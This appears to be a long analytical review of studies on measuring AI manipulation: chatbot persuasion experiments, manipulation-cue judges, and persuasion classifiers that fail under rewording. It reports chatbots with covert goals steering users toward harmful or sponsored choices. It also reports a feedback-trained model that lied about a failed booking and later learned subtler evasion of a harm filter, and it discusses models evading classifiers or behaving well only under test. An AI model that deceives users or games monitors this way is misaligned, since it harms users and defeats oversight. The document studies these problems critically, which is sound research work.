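| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | No |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | Yes |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | No |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | Yes |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | Yes |

On public policy, talking to either version of the chatbot changed more minds than reading the cards did. Telling the model to use cues made it use them more than three times as often, but made no significant difference to participants' beliefs or actions. In the covert-goal condition, 39 percent of participants agreed to sign a petition for the model's side, compared with 40 percent in the cue condition. In both conditions, 15 percent donated part of their bonus.

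The study could still have missed a small effect. The gap in flipped policy beliefs was between 3 and 4 percentage points, but with about 500 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 points in the opposite direction to nearly 10 points in the observed direction.

The cue condition strengthened more beliefs in both finance and health, and it also flipped more in health. The covert-goal model did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs about supplements. There were 12 comparisons between the chatbot conditions, including two action measures for each subject. The cue condition did better in all 12, sometimes by only a fraction of a percentage point, and the difference was significant in three. The instruction to use cues therefore probably helped a little overall.

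It is harder to say whether the cues themselves helped, because nobody counted them in the finance and health conversations. The covert-goal model was also told not to deceive anyone, so the cues were not the only difference between the two sets of instructions. In health, participants found the covert-goal model less helpful than the cue model and less knowledgeable (2.8 against 3.3 on a five-point scale). Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training on medical topics made the model stick closely to its script. The cue model may therefore have done better in health because it was livelier, which has little to do with manipulation.

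### Single cues and a doubtful judge

In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the model's position when the conversation contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it contained othering or doubt about their environment.

The model may have appealed to fear and guilt when people were already resisting, so it would be rash to conclude that these appeals backfire. Suppose it talks to 100 open-minded people and 100 stubborn ones. Without an appeal to fear, it persuades 60 percent of the open-minded people and 10 percent of the stubborn ones, and an appeal to fear raises both rates by 5 percentage points. If it uses fear on 20 of the open-minded people and 80 of the stubborn ones, it will persuade 25 of the 100 people who hear the appeal and 50 of the 100 who don't. Fear would seem to make the model less persuasive, even though it helped with both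 groups.

The topic could also produce a misleading link between a cue and persuasion. One of the American policies was ending federal funding for the public broadcasters NPR and PBS. A model arguing for that would naturally question whether their news is reliable, which fits the definition of doubt in one's environment. If people were easier to persuade about broadcasting than about other policies, the cue would appear persuasive even if it had no effect. The researchers did not correct these correlations for the number of tests they ran, and they revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

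The judge was also often unreliable on difficult replies. On clear examples, it matched outside experts' labels 95 percent of the time. The researchers then gave it up to 100 harder replies for each cue, all of which an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Measured against two human labellers, its accuracy fell to 57 percent, and about three in ten of its flags were wrong. Accuracy fell partly because this selection left out the obvious negatives.

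Experts also labelled a few of the hard replies. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and lay people, which is slightly worse than chance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge had learned a more stable idea of the cues than lay people have. But 0.15 is far below the usual minimum of 0.667, so the judge did not agree well with the experts either.

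Labelling errors tend to obscure the links between individual cues and beliefs. They affect the comparison between the cue and covert-goal conditions much less, because the researchers randomly assigned people to these conditions and measured their beliefs without using the judge.

### Everyday advice with a hidden incentive

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied 1,035 people in the US and UK who chose a practical question, on a subject such as money, work, health or relationships, and discussed it with GPT-4o. In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful or prosocial. With a harmful commercial incentive, for example, it steered people towards spending and sponsored options, and with the prosocial counterpart it pointed out cheaper ones. In half the conditions, the model had a profile of the person it was advising.

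Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. When the model had a harmful incentive, ratings moved about 10 points in the intended direction. They moved slightly the other way on average when it had a prosocial incentive, but that change was indistinguishable from zero. Giving the model a personal profile made no significant difference. Shen and colleagues think people may already have agreed with the prosocial statements, which would have left their ratings little room to move, so the results don't show that harmful incentives make a model more persuasive.

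They also ran manipulation detectors on the conversations and compared the scores with how far each person's belief had moved. Earlier researchers had developed these detectors on other material, including film dialogue and courtroom transcripts. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, most correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04. A general rating of persuasiveness had the highest correlation, 0.14, which accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in belief change.

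The detectors did poorly on this test, but a perfect detector might have done hardly any better. The test measured how far people's ratings moved but not in which direction, so a person who moved 20 points away from the chatbot's advice counted the same as one who moved 20 points towards it. Ratings also moved a lot for other reasons, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 22 points even when the model had no hidden incentive.

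Suppose a detector flagged every conversation with a harmful incentive and no others. If the changes in each group followed a bell curve, the average change, ignoring direction, would be about 19 points in the flagged conversations and 18 in the rest. The detector's flags would correlate with the size of the change at only about 0.06, and even with direction included, at about 0.2.

A score near zero is therefore weak evidence that a detector misses manipulation, and better evidence that it can't find the conversations that changed people's beliefs most. Shen and colleagues describe the detectors as "linguistic classifiers". They also asked four language models to predict the change in belief directly, and these predictions had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real changes. The models had an advantage because they saw each person's first rating as well as the transcript, and someone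 who starts at 95 can hardly go up. A model that predicts belief change well would also flag good teaching as readily as manipulation, since both can change beliefs.

### Does a list of tactics help?

The experiment in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made it easier to tell a bad outcome from a mere change of mind. Its 233 participants considered everyday scenarios, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, each with one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might have hidden subscription costs. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three versions of GPT-4o.

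The neutral version tried to help. A second version had the hidden goal of steering people to a particular harmful option and earned points for doing so. The third had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics. In the emotional scenarios, 13 percent of decisions shifted to a harmful option after a talk with the neutral version, compared with 42 percent for each of the other two. In the financial scenarios, the figures were 28 percent for the neutral version, 61 percent for the version with only the hidden goal and 60 percent for the one that also had the list. The paper's abstract gives the neutral figure for the financial scenarios as 36 percent, which still leaves a large gap.

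Sabour and colleagues conclude that hidden objectives alone are enough to influence decisions. That goes too far, because the version without a list of tactics was still told to consider each user's beliefs, emotions and personality-related vulnerabilities and to choose a strategy before replying. It may well have chosen the same tactics on its own. The experiment shows that a capable model doesn't need the list to influence decisions, but not how much the tactics matter.

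The tactics in the third version's replies were mostly friendly. Pleasure induction, or making the user feel good, appeared in 30 percent of its replies in the financial scenarios and 46 percent in the emotional ones. Guilt trips and urgency, both on Google DeepMind's list of cues, together appeared in only about 5 percent of replies in each set of scenarios. A judge looking for the eight cues would probably not have flagged most of this chatbot's flattery.

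Open tactics may even make people suspicious. In the financial scenarios, 29 percent of those who talked to the version with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13 percent of those who talked to the version with only the hidden goal. With about 39 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. Large majorities still found both versions helpful.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

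These experiments involved single sessions, but Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot. A third had an ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

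The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The difference may be partly because covert persuasion was possible only when a conversation offered an opportunity for it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force anyone to argue about politics.

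The open conversation changed beliefs far more than the covert chatbot did, but most people would call the chatbot more manipulative because it hid what it was doing. By that judgment, belief change is a poor measure of manipulation. Disclosure can remove the objection about concealment, and in *Just the Facts* (2026), telling participants that an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. Their belief in conspiracy theories still fell by about 9 points. An AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument reduced belief by about 4 points, which fits earlier findings by Hackenburg and colleagues on persuasion through large numbers of factual claims.

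### When manipulation fails

A defender of labels can object that all these researchers were measuring the wrong thing. Suppose an insurer's chatbot tells a widow that her late husband would be ashamed of her for cancelling a policy, and she cancels it anyway. The insurer has still treated her wrongly, and a label that flagged the message would be correct even though the message didn't change her decision.

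Akbulut and colleagues allow for such cases by separating process harm, the damage to people's thinking that El-Sayed's group focus on, from outcome harm. They hold that all manipulation does process harm, whether or not it works, but that it does outcome harm only if it succeeds and the change is against the person's interests. As proxies, they use how often cues appear for process harm and changes in belief and behaviour for outcome harm.

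With that distinction, the objection is largely right. A weak link between cues and changed beliefs counts against using the cues to predict outcomes, but it does not refute the claim that they mark a wrongful process. The researchers had suggested that if cues and changed beliefs were strongly associated, developers could use cues to estimate a model's effect on people before releasing it. Their policy results give little support to that idea. The limitation also matters for regulators, because the EU bans manipulative AI only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and a count of guilt appeals is poor evidence of such harm.

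Even a changed belief is only a rough guide to outcome harm. Someone who comes to support high-speed rail after talking to a chatbot has probably not been harmed. When Costello and colleagues had models argue for and against conspiracy theories, belief shifts of similar size left some people better informed and others worse informed. The results also depend on which outcome is measured. Arguing for a theory raised belief in it but had little effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote afterwards, whereas debunking improved the posts considerably.

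But even if the objection answers one kind of evidence against the labels, it is not evidence for them. The researchers assumed from their definitions that the eight cues mark process harm, and did not test this. Some of the definitions make the assumption doubtful. Suppose a chatbot reminds a man that he promised to drive his sister to hospital and that she will be stranded if he doesn't. The reminder fits the definition of an appeal to guilt, but he would deserve to feel guilty if he broke his promise, so flagging the reminder would be a mistake whether or not he went.

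Cue counts can also miss process harm. Akbulut and colleagues say that rational persuasion has transparent goals. The model with only a covert goal failed that standard in every conversation, yet more than 91 percent of its replies about policy contained no cue. A developer who relied on the count would have thought this model much less of a problem than the cue model, though the two influenced people about equally on policy.

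Failed manipulation is also hard to explain as process harm. The widow may have seen through the message at once, so that it didn't change her reasoning at all. In that case the wrong lies in what the insurer's chatbot was trying to do, as it would on Noggle's 1996 account.

Researchers could test for damage to people's thinking by checking whether they still respond to the quality of an argument. They could give some participants a strong argument and others a weak one, each with or without an appeal to guilt. Suppose that without the appeal, the strong argument shifts opinions by 10 points and the weak one by 2, while with it, both shift opinions by 6. The average shift is 6 points either way, so researchers who compared only averages would find no effect. Yet the appeal has stopped people from telling a good argument from a bad one, which is what process harm is supposed to mean. The same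 test could also show that an appeal does not cause this harm, for example if people reminded of a real promise could still tell the difference just as well.

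## Whether automatic classifiers survive rewording

Nobody can read every chatbot reply, so applying rhetorical labels at scale requires software. To build a classifier, developers usually start with passages that annotators have labelled. They then train a model to predict those labels, adjusting its internal numbers many thousands of times to reduce its errors.

A classifier can learn any pattern that predicts the label, even one unrelated to the annotators' reasons for applying it. If most of the "appeal to fear" passages in the training data come from furious articles about migration, the classifier can do well by looking for exclamation marks and the word "invasion". It may then miss a calm appeal to fear, such as "People who skip this test often find out too late", and flag a historian's account of the Norman invasion.

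### Accuracy on ordinary text

Researchers usually score these classifiers with a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of real cases that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 passages in a collection appeal to fear. A classifier flags 80 passages, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 50 percent, its recall is 40 percent and its F1 is 0.44.

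The classifier in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* is part of a browser extension with more than 140,000 users. Across 23 techniques and nine languages, it has a macro F1 of 23.7 and a micro F1 of 41.8, on a scale of 0 to 100. Macro F1 gives each technique equal weight, while micro F1 pools all the decisions, so common techniques count for more. If precision and recall were equal, a macro F1 of about 24 would mean that, for a typical technique, about three in four highlights were wrong and the tool missed about three in four real cases.

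A 2025 competition produced better results on an easier question. In *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) asked teams to detect whether a paragraph contained any of 25 techniques, and then to name the techniques. The table compares the best scores with the F1, calculated from the published counts, that a program would get by flagging every paragraph.

| Language | Paragraphs with a technique | F1 from flagging everything | Best F1 for detection | Best macro F1 for naming |
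|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 54% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Croatian | 46% | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Polish | 63% | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Russian | 75% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Slovene | 32% | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

The Russian and Slovene detection scores are almost the same, but flagging everything would score nearly as well in Russian and much worse in Slovene. The Croatian test had only 74 paragraphs. No system reached 0.5 at naming techniques, even on micro F1, and Piskorski and colleagues judge performance to be "below usable levels" even for the easier techniques.

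Results on a related collection, published in 2026, are no better. Piskorski and colleagues trained models to find the 25 techniques in single sentences. The models had macro F1 scores of 0.24 in Bulgarian, 0.23 in Polish and 0.07 in Russian, which had much less training data. They also built a deliberately simple program that used only runs of three to five characters, and tested it on passages already known to contain a technique. It scored 0.60 to 0.68 on loaded language in Bulgarian and Polish, and 0.59 on repetition, but no more than 0.07 on straw men and false equivalence. This is partly because those two labels were rare, but the letters in a passage also may not show what an opponent really said.

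None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026. Those models would probably do better, but disagreement among annotators would still limit their scores.

### New material and altered text

A classifier can fail on new material even when nobody is trying to fool it. *Robust Detection of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Księżniak, Węcel and Sawiński, 2025) describes one of the strongest detection systems in the 2025 competition. In tests on the competition's training data, the system's average F1 ranged from 0.67 to 0.98, depending on the language and settings. On English news from an older collection, it fell to between 0.16 and 0.21. About 29 percent of the sentences in that collection contain a persuasion technique, so if the test sample was similar, flagging every sentence would have given an F1 of about 0.45.

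The language, the type of text and the list of techniques all changed at once, so this drop does not show that the system had learned style in particular. To make the system more robust, the team had trained it on pairs of passages with the same meaning, one persuasive and one neutral. This raised the English score from 0.17 to 0.21 at best. Piskorski and colleagues think the training made the system less dependent on stylistic cues. But the paired passages differed mainly in style, so learning to tell them apart may instead have made the system less dependent on topic.

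*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark that tests whether small alterations to a text, meant to preserve its meaning, change a classifier's decision. One of its four tasks is to recognise sentences that contain propaganda techniques. Four classifiers had F1 scores of 0.49 to 0.68 on that task before any alteration. The researchers then altered the text with eight automated methods. Averaged over the classifiers, the least effective method changed 21 percent of decisions and the most effective changed 84 percent.

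The 84 percent figure overstates how often propaganda would escape detection. It also counts innocent sentences that a classifier began to flag, and some alterations damaged the meaning. The test allowed unlimited attempts against each classifier, which a real platform might not. But Przybyła and colleagues read 20 of the most successful alterations against the weakest classifier and found that half kept exactly the same meaning and none changed it much. They concluded that propaganda recognition appears to rely on stylistic features. Larger models were usually more accurate on BODEGA's tasks, but they were not reliably harder to fool.

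Later studies have found similar weaknesses in detectors of false news and misinformation. In *MPCG* (2025), classifiers lost up to 35.6 points of F1 when language models rewrote the claims, though the rewriting also changed the meaning somewhat. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) tested language models that judged whether news was true without any special training for the task. On the most damaging set of restyled articles, the models scored significantly below chance, about 50 percent, with every dataset, so the new style must have pushed their verdicts toward the wrong answer rather than just making them random.

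Rewording can also cause classifiers to flag honest text. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes earlier research in which detectors labelled real news as fake after a language model had paraphrased it. A manipulation filter with the same fault could penalise an honest chatbot for its style.

### Overt and subtle persuasion by AI

AI-written persuasion can be easier or harder to detect than human persuasion, depending on what the AI is meant to write. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik et al., 2026) tests this with Persuaficial, a benchmark of about 65,000 AI-written texts in six languages. The researchers had four language models write new versions of persuasive passages from news articles, diplomats' posts and the ChangeMyView forum. Four models then judged whether each text was persuasive.

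In the English texts, persuasion was about as easy to detect in plain paraphrases as in the human originals, with an average F1 only 0.67 percent lower. Compared with the originals, F1 was 5.33 percent higher on rewrites meant to strengthen the persuasion, 9.75 percent higher on texts the model wrote freely from a short summary, and 20.42 percent lower on rewrites meant to make the persuasion subtler. The other five languages followed the same pattern.

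The detectors behind this average differed widely. On texts based on news articles, GPT-4.1 Mini's F1 fell from 0.74 for human writing to 0.40 for subtle AI writing. If both tests used the same non-persuasive texts, these scores imply that it caught roughly 60 to 70 percent of the persuasive human texts but only 25 to 30 percent of the subtle AI ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 fell less, from 0.76 to 0.65, but the lower score is still below the 0.67 it would have got by flagging every text, since half the texts in each test were persuasive. On the forum comments, no detector clearly beat 0.67, even with the human originals.

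*When Agents Persuade*, a 2026 study, also suggests that overt AI propaganda is easy to detect. A detector flagged 99 percent of the propaganda articles written by GPT-4o and by a Mistral model, and 77 percent of those written by Llama 3.1. It also flagged 14 percent of Llama's ordinary articles and 25 percent of Mistral's. The ordinary Llama articles it flagged contained slightly more rhetorical techniques than those it didn't, 2.6 on average compared with 2.2.

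A detector that passes a subtle text has not necessarily made a mistake. Suppose a chatbot replaces "This deadly condition will kill you" with "Many people in your position prefer not to wait." A classifier that no longer finds loaded language is correct, because the chatbot has switched to another technique. A more robust classifier for loaded language would not help, although one for appeals to popularity might. If the chatbot had instead kept the loaded language but used a phrase the classifier didn't recognize, better training could fix the problem.

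Human checkers judged that nearly all of the sampled AI texts in Persuaficial were still persuasive and followed the instructions, but nobody measured whether the subtle versions changed readers' minds. Subtlety might make a message less effective as well as harder to detect.

### Penalising flagged wording

A chatbot can evade a classifier without intending to. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce whatever earns the most reward. If a developer rewards sales and penalises flagged wording, training will favour replies that sell without being flagged.

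Suppose a chatbot sells a supplement that does not work. Its developer gives it one point for each sale and subtracts half a point for each flag. The table shows how many points each of three kinds of reply would earn in 100 conversations.

| Reply | Sales | Flags | Points without the penalty | Points with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming sales pitch | 30 | 80 | 30 | −10 |
| Calm sales pitch | 25 | 10 | 25 | 20 |
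| Honest advice | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The penalty switches training from favouring the alarming pitch to favouring the calm one. The developer sees flags fall from 80 to 10. Sales of the useless supplement fall only from 30 to 25. The penalty does some good, since fewer people buy the supplement and nobody has to read the alarming pitch, but the fall in flags makes the improvement look much larger than it is.

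Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report a similar result in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small Llama model that had already had safety training and trained it to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking failed with an error the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

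The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer people away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The question would be harmless from a friend, but here it helped the model avoid admitting that the booking had failed.

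This experiment is stronger evidence for the general mechanism than for any claim about rhetorical labels. The judge screened for harm, not for a list of techniques, and the users were simulated. In the other settings, filtering often reduced harmful behaviour. Still, the model developed the subtler behaviour without instructions to get past the judge.

Williams and colleagues also found that when only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable, a model learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. An auditor who read 50 random conversations from such a system would have a 36 percent chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

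Later work has strengthened the case that rewards can corrupt what a model says. For example, Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants made far more false claims about products after training on human ratings. A more hopeful result comes from *When Agents Persuade*, where fine-tuning reduced the models' use of propaganda. But the researchers measured this with a propaganda detector and a count of techniques, so a model that had learned to persuade without those techniques would have appeared to improve just as much. A more direct test would reward a chatbot for changing people's minds, penalise it for labelled techniques, and then check how much it still persuades and how often it misleads.

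### Retraining and reading more

Developers can address this fragility by collecting the reworded replies, labelling them and retraining the classifier to recognise the same technique in different words. In *MPCG*, most of the loss in accuracy came with the first round of rewriting, and scores then levelled off, so examples from one round might help a classifier with later ones. However, Piskorski and colleagues found no relationship between using extra training data and success at detecting persuasion in the 2025 competition.

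The developer also has to keep retraining the classifier as the chatbot changes. If the developer trains the chatbot against each new version of the classifier, the chatbot can again learn wording that the classifier misses. The developer could slow this down by keeping a separate classifier only for checks. That would show whether a fall in flags reflects better behaviour or just different wording, unless both classifiers miss the same wording.

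Another response is to give the classifier more context. *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse* (2026) compared a classifier that used only the text of comments with one that also used broader patterns in how people took part in the discussion. Both lost accuracy as language models rewrote the comments, but the second held up better. Similarly, a classifier given a whole chatbot conversation could detect that the chatbot keeps recommending one product, even if it words each recommendation differently.

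Evidence from outside the text can be more stable still, because a writer cannot alter it by choosing different words. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) compared ways of identifying automated accounts. When the researchers rewrote the bots' posts, a classifier based on content fell from an F1 of 0.73 to 0.64, while one based on the accounts' behaviour stayed at 0.92. The behavioural classifier's score could not have changed, because it did not use the text, and the researchers did not test what would happen if the bots changed their behaviour too.

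Retraining and longer transcripts can make a classifier more robust, but they cannot reveal a drug company's payment that never comes up in the conversation.

### When manipulation is rare

Even a classifier that survives rewording will raise mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose a company's chatbot writes 100,000 replies a day and 2 percent of them are manipulative. A classifier that catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest would flag 1,600 manipulative replies and 9,800 legitimate ones each day.

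| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Legitimate | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| Total | 11,400 | 88,600 | 100,000 |

Only 1,600 of the 11,400 flags (14 percent) are correct. If the company blocked every flagged reply, it would block about six legitimate replies for each manipulative one. If the chatbot's wording became subtler and the classifier caught only 40 percent of manipulative replies, the share of correct flags would fall to about 8 percent.

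A published test score could easily hide this problem. The same classifier would have an F1 of 0.84 on a test in which half the replies were manipulative, but only 0.24 on the company's real traffic. Its error rates would be the same in both cases, but a much larger share of the real traffic would be legitimate replies that it could flag by mistake.

The classifier would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10 percent to about 1.6 percent for half of its flags to be right while it still caught 80 percent of the manipulation. The company could try acting only on flags the classifier was very confident about, which would normally remove many false alarms but miss more manipulation. But *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* found that language models' confidence became unreliable on some restyled news, and advises against using confidence to make decisions about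 text that someone may have restyled.

The flags could still help human reviewers decide where to look. A reviewer who read only flagged replies would find manipulation about seven times as often as one who read replies at random. But reading all of the day's flagged replies would take 380 hours at two minutes each.

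## Tests that use more than the wording

The honest chatbot and the paid one use the same words about cardiologists, but they differ in who pays them, what information they have about the user, and how they would respond in other circumstances. Testers can examine these differences directly or study what happens to users. The table lists five ways to do this. Each fits some accounts of manipulation better than others, and none was designed to test for pressure.

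| Test | Account it fits best | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Are the claims true and relevant, and is anything important missing? | Trickery, judged by the facts | The facts about the subject and the user, including any the speaker left out |
| Would the influence still work if the user knew about it? | Hidden influence | What the system is doing, and how people react when they find out |
| Would the system say the same if the facts or its incentives changed? | Failing to track reasons, and disregard | The ability to rerun the system |
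| Does the method favour true conclusions over false ones? | Disregard | Results from both sides of questions with known answers |
| Do people's views change as they would after informed deliberation? | Bypassing reason | Polls of people who have deliberated on the same question |

### Truth, relevance and omissions

To apply the first test to the cardiologist sentence, a tester would check whether most cardiologists advise the drug, whether people who skip it have more heart attacks, and whether either fact applies to this user. Walton's critical questions would serve as a checklist. Both chatbots pass the first two checks. The honest one also passes the third because its user has the condition the drug treats, while the paid one fails it because it has data showing that its user would not benefit.

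The tester needs to see the user's data to reach that verdict. Someone also has to decide which omissions matter, which is easy when a chatbot fails to mention that a drug would not work but harder when it leaves out a rare side effect.

This test does not distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate deception, so the pharmacist who sincerely recommends the wrong drug fails it too. It also passes Gorin's schemer, whose two months of advice were sound, and the husband who truthfully says he will hurt himself if his wife won't eat his cooking.

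### Telling the user

The disclosure test is whether an influence would still work if the user knew about it. The honest chatbot could add, "Nobody is paying me to say this, and your records show that you have the condition it treats," and its advice would probably become more convincing. If the paid chatbot added, "The manufacturer is paying me, and my data show that this drug won't help you," hardly anyone would take the drug.

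But suppose the paid chatbot disclosed only the payment. Some users would reason that a company can pay to promote a good drug, and would follow the advice anyway. The test's result therefore depends on how much the tester discloses.

In a study of book promotion, Salvi and colleagues found that a limited disclosure did little to protect people. They randomly designated a fifth of the books in a catalogue of real titles as sponsored, then asked 2,012 ebook readers in the US to choose a book from it. Some participants used a search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

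| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

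The warning and labels reduced the share of people choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Without them, only 22 percent of people who talked to the persuading chatbot noticed any bias, though those who did could usually name the right books.

A detection score of 35 percent seems low, given that the labels were on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with how the chatbot argued. Some participants may also have thought that openly labelled promotion didn't count as bias.

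Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, and persuasion made no significant difference. The researchers next explained the whole experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the choice again. In the three persuasion conditions, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points, a net loss of roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. So most people who had kept their book still wanted it after learning about the steering, but only a minority of participants had kept it in the first place. Participants could not swap their book for another, so the result does not show that they would have chosen the same one without the chatbot's influence.

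Taken literally, the disclosure test implies that the persuading chatbot was not manipulative, because most of its influence persisted despite the warning. That seems wrong, since the chatbot tripled the share of people who chose what a sponsor wanted. Its influence may have persisted because the warning disclosed too little. People learned that the chatbot would promote some books, but not how it would treat the others. The full explanation lowered the keep rate by as much among people who had seen the warning as among those who had not, which suggests that both groups learned something new from it. People may also be unable to resist some influences they know about, such as a child's nagging.

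Honest influence can also fail the test. A charity might raise less money if it captioned a photograph of a hungry child "We chose this picture because it raises the most money," even if the hunger is as bad as it looks. Influence that fails is worth investigating, but a pass is only weak evidence that it isn't manipulative.

### Changing the facts and the incentives

Someone with access to the two chatbots could tell them apart by rerunning them with a different patient or payment. The table shows how the answers would change if one chatbot's answers depended on the medical facts and the other's depended on the payment.

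| Would the drug help this user? | Is the company paying? | Chatbot that follows the facts | Chatbot that follows the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Recommends it | Recommends it |
| Yes | No | Recommends it | Does not |
| No | Yes | Does not | Recommends it |
| No | No | Does not | Does not |

The two chatbots behave identically when the drug helps and the company pays, and also when neither is true. To distinguish them, a tester needs cases in which only one is true. An honest chatbot's recommendation should stay the same whether or not the company pays, but its wording may change because it should mention the payment.

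The book experiment included a comparison of this kind. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no better on average than the rest, and a chatbot recommending books only on the basis of readers' tastes would have described both groups in much the same way. The chatbot that only listed sponsored books first did so. The one told to persuade wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book than on each unsponsored one, and it added caveats and warnings to the unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often. It seldom made outright false claims, so a fact-checker would have found little to correct, and someone reading a single conversation might have taken the caveats for frankness.

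Shen and colleagues also ran GPT-4o with and without a hidden incentive, but they measured changes in users' beliefs rather than in the advice. They included prosocial incentives, which is useful because a system can fail to track reasons even when it steers people toward sensible choices. For example, a chatbot told to favour cheap options might push one on a user who needs the expensive version.

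The same model can answer the same question differently each time, so testers need many runs. Suppose a chatbot recommends a drug in 62 of 100 runs with a payment and 55 of 100 without one. That gap could easily be due to chance. Testers would need nearly 800 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points.

Outsiders usually can't change a company's instructions or see who is paying it, so Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits of the instructions and the chatbot's behaviour. A model might also detect a test and behave well only while it lasts. Testers can't turn off an incentive that comes from training, such as keeping users engaged, but developers can compare a model before and after the training, as Liang and colleagues did with their shopping assistants.

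A chatbot can pass this test and still give bad advice, because it may respond to the medical facts but misunderstand them. Someone would also have to check whether what it says is true.

### Methods that favour the truth

In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander proposes judging methods of persuasion by whether they work equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. If they do, he calls them symmetric weapons. Violence is symmetric because a villain's punches hurt as much as a hero's. Rhetoric is also symmetric, since both Martin Luther King and Hitler made persuasive emotional appeals. A health agency can make a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos.

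Alexander calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it gives an advantage to the side that is right. Klenk similarly asks whether a method reveals reasons, and Gorin's condition concerns methods that do not reliably track them.

Alexander's test sorts methods by kind, as rhetorical labels do, but researchers can measure whether a method favours the truth instead of deciding by definition. The results might not match the usual lists of manipulative methods. Alexander expects the side that is right to be able to cite more experts, at least in ideal conditions. If so, appeals to authority favour the truth, although *SafePersuasion* classes them as manipulative.

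In experiments by Costello and colleagues, the standard GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. When the researchers told it to be truthful, it was 2.4 times as effective at debunking as at promoting. Since most of the theories were false, the instruction generally made the model better at persuading people of true claims than of false ones.

Researchers can run such experiments only on questions with known answers, which leaves out most disputes about values. Alexander also concedes that the ideal conditions for debate may never occur. In a follow-up essay, reposted by Play Podcasts, he worries that the asymmetry could sometimes favor the wrong side. A village might soak a root vegetable for three days before eating it, long after everyone has forgotten that this removes a poison. A reformer with sensible arguments against wasting time could win the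 debate, and the villagers would stop soaking the vegetable and fall ill.

The test also can't show whether a particular speech is manipulative. King used a method that also works for demagogues, but it would be absurd to call him manipulative for that reason. Alexander thinks good people should use symmetric weapons when their opponents do, but should not rely on them in the long run.

### Comparison with informed deliberation

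In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a representative sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and then answer the same questions again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the resulting changes of opinion as a standard for judging chatbots' influence. People who disagree about which policies are right can still accept this standard, as long as they agree that deliberation is a fair way to change someone's mind.

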